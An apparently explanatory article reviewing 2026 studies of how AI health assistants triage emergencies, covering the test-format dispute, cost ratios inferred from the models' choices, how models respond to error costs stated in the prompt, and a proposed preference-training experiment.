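The assistant under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergencies, telling those patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged most of the patients who could have stayed at home, but usually by one level, and sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios. The assistant under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In the asthma case, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". When missing an emergency is much worse than a needless visit, a patient should go to hospital well before anyone can prove the emergency.

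The assistant made no such mistakes in 128 further responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Over all six scenarios, it under-triaged 17% of emergencies, and the 52% figure mostly reflects one asthma case. A reviewer noted in the published peer review that the 16 variants hardly changed the advice, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

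The vignettes with two acceptable levels give broader evidence of how the assistant leans. In 12 scenarios, doctors accepted either the emergency department or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, and the assistant chose the appointment 73% of the time. It became more cautious when it had less information, as it should when one mistake is much worse than the other. According to the study's supplement, removing the test results raised over-triage from 34% to 95% among patients who could have stayed at home, and lowered under-triage of emergencies from 56% to 47%, though the second change could easily be due to chance. But the assistant also changed its advice for a weaker reason, a comment from friends or family. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, adding such a comment raised the share of responses that departed from the usual advice from 3% to 13%.

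### Did the format of the test cause the failures?

OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object more specifically that the study's prompt set conditions that real patients do not. The assistant had to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

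They tested five leading models on 17 scenarios of their own. Written as ordinary messages from patients, with no required format, the scenarios produced the right advice 70% of the time, compared with 64% in the exam format. The effect was much larger in the asthma case, where they kept the clinical details the same and changed only the form of the answer:

| Model | Emergency advice, forced letter | Emergency advice, free text |
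|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 each | 25 of 25 each |

However, the pattern reversed on Ramaswamy and colleagues' original prompts, which also force a choice of letter. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 responses about asthma and ketoacidosis, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16. Removing the exam instructions from those prompts helped some models and hurt others. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. Their results are good evidence that 52% is not a stable estimate of how often such assistants miss emergencies. They are weaker evidence for the claim in their paper's title, because the effect of format clearly depends on the model.

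A follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), examined the internal activity of three small open models. Answering in free text instead of picking a letter raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 17 percentage points but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10. In both formats, a simple probe of the models' internal activity while they processed the case description could detect whether the case was an emergency, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The probe did worse at the point where the model picked a letter. The format therefore seems to affect how a model turns its assessment into an answer more than the assessment itself. Some free-text replies also gave conditional advice, such as emergency care above one blood pressure and a same-day appointment below it, which no single letter can express.

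*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on a much larger scale. It combined five public datasets, including the ChatGPT Health vignettes, and tested 12 models on 527 cases with one clearly right level of urgency. Each model answered every case both as a multiple-choice question and as a conversation. GPT-4.1 then judged how much urgency the conversational reply conveyed.

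| Model | Under-triage, choice → conversation | Over-triage, choice → conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7% → 26% | 8% → 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% → 17% | 18% → 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% → 18% | 14% → 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% → 29% | 6% → 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% → 36% | 31% → 3% |
| Average of all 12 | 12% → 24% | 18% → 5% |

Conversation increased under-triage and reduced over-triage in all 12 models. On average, total errors fell only from 29.4 to 28.5 per hundred cases. But conversation added about 12 cases of under-triage per hundred and removed about 13 of over-triage, so it does more harm overall if an average case of under-triage is even 10% worse than an average case of over-triage. Half of the test cases were emergencies, far more than an assistant would normally see, and conversation would look better with fewer of them.

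Linzmayer and colleagues found that the conversational replies to emergencies commonly open with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and list the reasons to go to hospital only later. Whether this counts as under-triage depends on how a reader interprets it. GPT-4.1, which judged the replies, agreed with human labellers on 75% to 84% of a sample, while two humans agreed with each other on 73%, so it was about as reliable as a person. But nobody measured what patients would do after reading the replies.

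A conversational format can thus fix the asthma case and still make advice less urgent on average. Newer models also miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. The under-triage rate in 50 high-risk responses was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

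### Working out a cost ratio from an assistant's choices

An assistant may miss an emergency because it doesn't recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger but requires more certainty before sending anyone to hospital. Better medical knowledge would fix the first problem, and a different cost ratio would fix the second. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by asking models about the ChatGPT Health vignettes in two separate conversations. In one, the model gave the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In the other, it answered yes or no when asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now.

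Suppose a model recommends a visit whenever it estimates the probability of an emergency to be above 9%. By the cost-threshold formula, it is acting as if a missed emergency were 10 times as bad as a needless visit. A human judge's cost ratio can be inferred in a similar way from choices between gambles, except that here the model supplies the probabilities itself.

Real choices don't switch cleanly at one probability, so the researchers fit a curve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, set out the underlying model, which also allows for a third option of deferring. With only two options, it becomes

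$$\text{log-odds of choosing hospital}=p\,C_{\text{miss}}-(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}},$$

where $p$ is the model's stated probability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected costs in place of scores. If $C_{\text{miss}}$ is 20 and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ is 2, the model chooses hospital 29% of the time when $p$ is 5%, half of the time when $p$ is 9%, and 92% of the time when $p$ is 20%. Doubling both costs makes the switch sharper but leaves it at 9%. The ratio of the costs determines where the choices switch, and their overall size only describes how consistent the choices are.

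The team tested six models at three levels of reasoning each. For the main analysis they used 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies, and left out cases where doctors were unsure whether an urgent patient needed the emergency department. The four models they highlight had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, so their probabilities ranked emergencies above other cases very reliably. Their decisions differed much more. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. With no costs stated, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital.

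ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and sent about 50 patients to hospital needlessly. Sending all 576 patients would have missed nobody and caused 512 needless visits. If a missed emergency is more than about 14 times as bad as a needless visit, this crude policy would have been better than the assistant's advice.

The implied cost ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, varying with both the model and its reasoning level. Yamin and colleagues conclude that clinicians could not easily predict a model's default priorities. A hospital that switched models, or changed the reasoning setting to save money, could change its triage policy without knowing it.

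Yamin and colleagues also argue that an implicit reluctance to over-refer explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. This explanation is harder to accept for the main set of cases. If the probabilities for emergencies and for other cases were normally distributed with the same spread, a model with an AUROC of 0.95 that sent 10% of the other patients to hospital would catch about 85% of the emergencies. If it were so reluctant that it caught only 48%, it would send fewer than 1% of the others. ChatGPT Health made too many errors of both kinds for a high threshold alone to explain them. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the product may not have followed a single consistent set of costs. The gap was smaller when they counted the doubtful urgent cases as emergencies, which raised the number of emergencies to 640 out of 1,248.

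The comparison with the product has other weaknesses. The version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards. The team therefore used GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model the product ran on. GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the product's more closely than those of any other model they tried. But the product had chosen among four levels, while GPT-5-mini answered yes or no, and the dispute over format shows how much that can matter. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis also come from the same two scenarios as before, so an AUROC of 0.99 is weak evidence of how well a model would rank emergencies in general.

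An implied cost ratio is also only as meaningful as the probabilities behind it. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of an emergency for patients of whom only 10% have one, and sends everyone at 30% or above to hospital. Its implied ratio is 2.3, but the ratio based on actual risk is 9. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so their defaults describe how their decisions relate to their own probability estimates and may differ considerably from the trade-off patients experience.

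### Stating the costs in the prompt

The same team then told the models what the errors cost. In one prompt, they assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. The stated ratios ranged from 1:100 to 100:1. For each one, the researchers calculated the ratio implied by the model's decisions and compared it with the stated ratio.

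| Models | Effect of the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 at every reasoning level; GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 with reasoning | Implied ratio close to the stated one over most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Implied ratio moves the right way but too little, especially at the extremes |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 with little or no reasoning | Implied ratio stays high and hardly moves |

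Giving the models the probability threshold instead of the costs produced similar results. Across models and prompts, generally 80% to 100% of decisions matched a rule of choosing hospital whenever the probability was above one fixed value.

For GPT-5-mini with reasoning, stating a cost ratio of 5 or 10 raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly 50% without adding needless visits. A change in costs alone should only lower the model's threshold, which normally catches more emergencies but also adds needless visits. Stating the costs may therefore also have made the model's decisions follow its probabilities more closely.

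A dampened response is a practical problem for severe errors. If a hospital asks for a ratio of 100 and the model acts on 20, it will send patients to hospital only when the chance of an emergency is above 4.8%, instead of 1%. Patients between those two thresholds will get the wrong advice by the hospital's own standard. The hospital could ask for a higher ratio to compensate, but it would have to test whether the model responds.

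Results were less encouraging in an earlier study by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, which tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis, with deferral as a third option. All three models struggled to describe the error costs that best explained their decisions and to adopt costs stated in the prompt. Asking an assistant how it weighs the two errors is therefore a poor substitute for inferring the weights from its choices.

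Instead of relying on the model to follow a cost ratio in the prompt, a developer can ask only for its probability and apply a threshold outside the model. Yamin and colleagues chose the threshold for each model that gave the lowest total cost on the cases doctors had reviewed. The stated probabilities need not be calibrated, because the threshold is fitted to reviewed cases. If a hospital wants a ratio of 5 and a stated 40% works best on its reviewed cases, it can use 40% as the threshold or put the corresponding ratio of 1.5 in the prompt instead of 5.

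The team chose the thresholds on the same cases it used to display them, so the results are likely to be somewhat optimistic. Unlike conformal risk control, the method does not correct for luck. The main set has only two emergency scenarios, so a hospital would need its own reviewed cases.

### Models that encode the costs but don't use them

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker responses to stated costs. The study tested four older models: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Each model received eight facts about a woman, such as her age and glucose level, and classified her risk of developing diabetes as HIGH or LOW. The data covered 768 women. Each prompt gave one of 11 cost ratios, worded in one of three equivalent ways.

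The researchers measured the probabilities each model gave to HIGH and LOW as its next word. Raising the cost of a missed diagnosis from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should make HIGH more likely. Raising the cost of a false alarm in the same way should make LOW more likely. Of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing, only the two larger models with the original phrasing passed both tests.

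In many of the failures, the answers moved the same way whichever error became more costly, as if the model were reacting to the larger number and ignoring which error it referred to. Under one rewording, Qwen-2.5-32B favoured LOW more strongly as missed diagnoses became more costly. The count of two depends somewhat on which ratios are compared, because Llama-3.1-70B's answers moved in opposite directions under all three phrasings when the larger ratio was 10 instead of 20. The tests did not measure whether changes in the right direction were large enough.

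The models did have the relevant information. Probes of their internal activity predicted which women would develop diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods, with an AUROC of about 0.83. Probes also identified which error the prompt had described as worse, though this is weaker evidence because the prompts for the two cases contained different words. Both kinds of information were still present in the layers where the model was forming its answer. As in the study of multiple-choice formats, the models seem to have trouble using the information to make a decision.

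Several differences could explain why Yamin and colleagues found so much better results:

- *Reasoning.* The older models had to answer with their next word, with no room to work out a threshold. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 also hardly responded to costs when they had little or no reasoning, which makes this the best-supported explanation. GPT-5.4 is an exception, because it followed the costs even with minimal reasoning.
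- *Size and generation.* Only the larger models passed in the diabetes test, and the models in the triage test were all newer. The two studies share no model, so size and age can't be separated.
- *The question.* A yes-or-no question about going to hospital asks for an action, which should depend on costs. A woman's risk of diabetes is the same whatever a false alarm costs, so a model that gives the same label at every cost ratio may be answering the question literally.
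- *The instructions.* The triage prompt told the model to minimise expected cost and said that it had training in decision analysis. The basic diabetes prompt only stated how the costs compared.

Running both prompts on both sets of models, with and without reasoning, would show whether the prompt, the model or the reasoning matters most. It would also test whether the newer models still follow the costs when the wording changes, since the triage study stated them in only two closely related ways.

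Default behaviour also depends on the task. The four older models, including Llama-3.1-8B, were cautious when no costs were stated. They answered HIGH for 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 51% to 72% of those who did not. But when *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on simulated patients with fever in Nigerian clinics, the model downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies from immediate referral to same-day referral, so a cost ratio measured on one task may not carry over to another.

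### Does preference training set the default?

None of these studies isolates preference training as the cause of an assistant's default error costs. They tested finished models, whose caution could come from medical text in the original training data, example answers, preference comparisons or later reinforcement learning. A product adds its own instructions and safeguards. Changing the reasoning level also alters the implied cost ratio, without any further preference training.

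The softened urgency in *AcuityBench* could come from a preference for calm, polite replies or from imitation of how doctors write to patients. Comparing assistants from different companies can't show which explanation is right, because the assistants differ in every stage of training.

A suitable experiment would start from one model that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers, and make several copies. Each copy would get the same preference training on the same prompts and pairs of replies, and only the rule for choosing the winner would differ:

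| Copy | How the winner is chosen in triage comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | No triage comparisons, only everyday requests |
| 2 | The advice that proved right for that patient |
| 3 | The advice with the lower expected cost at a ratio of 5 |
| 4 | The advice with the lower expected cost at a ratio of 50 |

The training cases would need to vary widely in the probability of an emergency. Some would need to fall between 2% and 17%, where cost ratios of 5 and 50 call for different advice. Without those cases, copies 3 and 4 would receive identical labels. Researchers would repeat each training run several times and infer the cost ratio before and after training, using new cases drawn from dozens of emergency scenarios.

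If preference training sets the default, copy 4 should be much more cautious than copy 3, and copy 2 should reassure patients whose chance of an emergency is below 50%. If all the copies move by the same amount, the cause is something they share, such as the general style of the preferred replies. Copy 1 would show how much of the change comes from everyday, non-medical comparisons.

Preference training can make a model state more extreme probabilities, which would change the implied ratio even if every decision stayed the same. The researchers should therefore also measure each copy's decisions against a fixed scale, such as doctors' estimates of the chance of an emergency in each case. They should test both yes-or-no answers and ordinary conversation, because training might change how urgent a reply sounds without changing the decision behind it.
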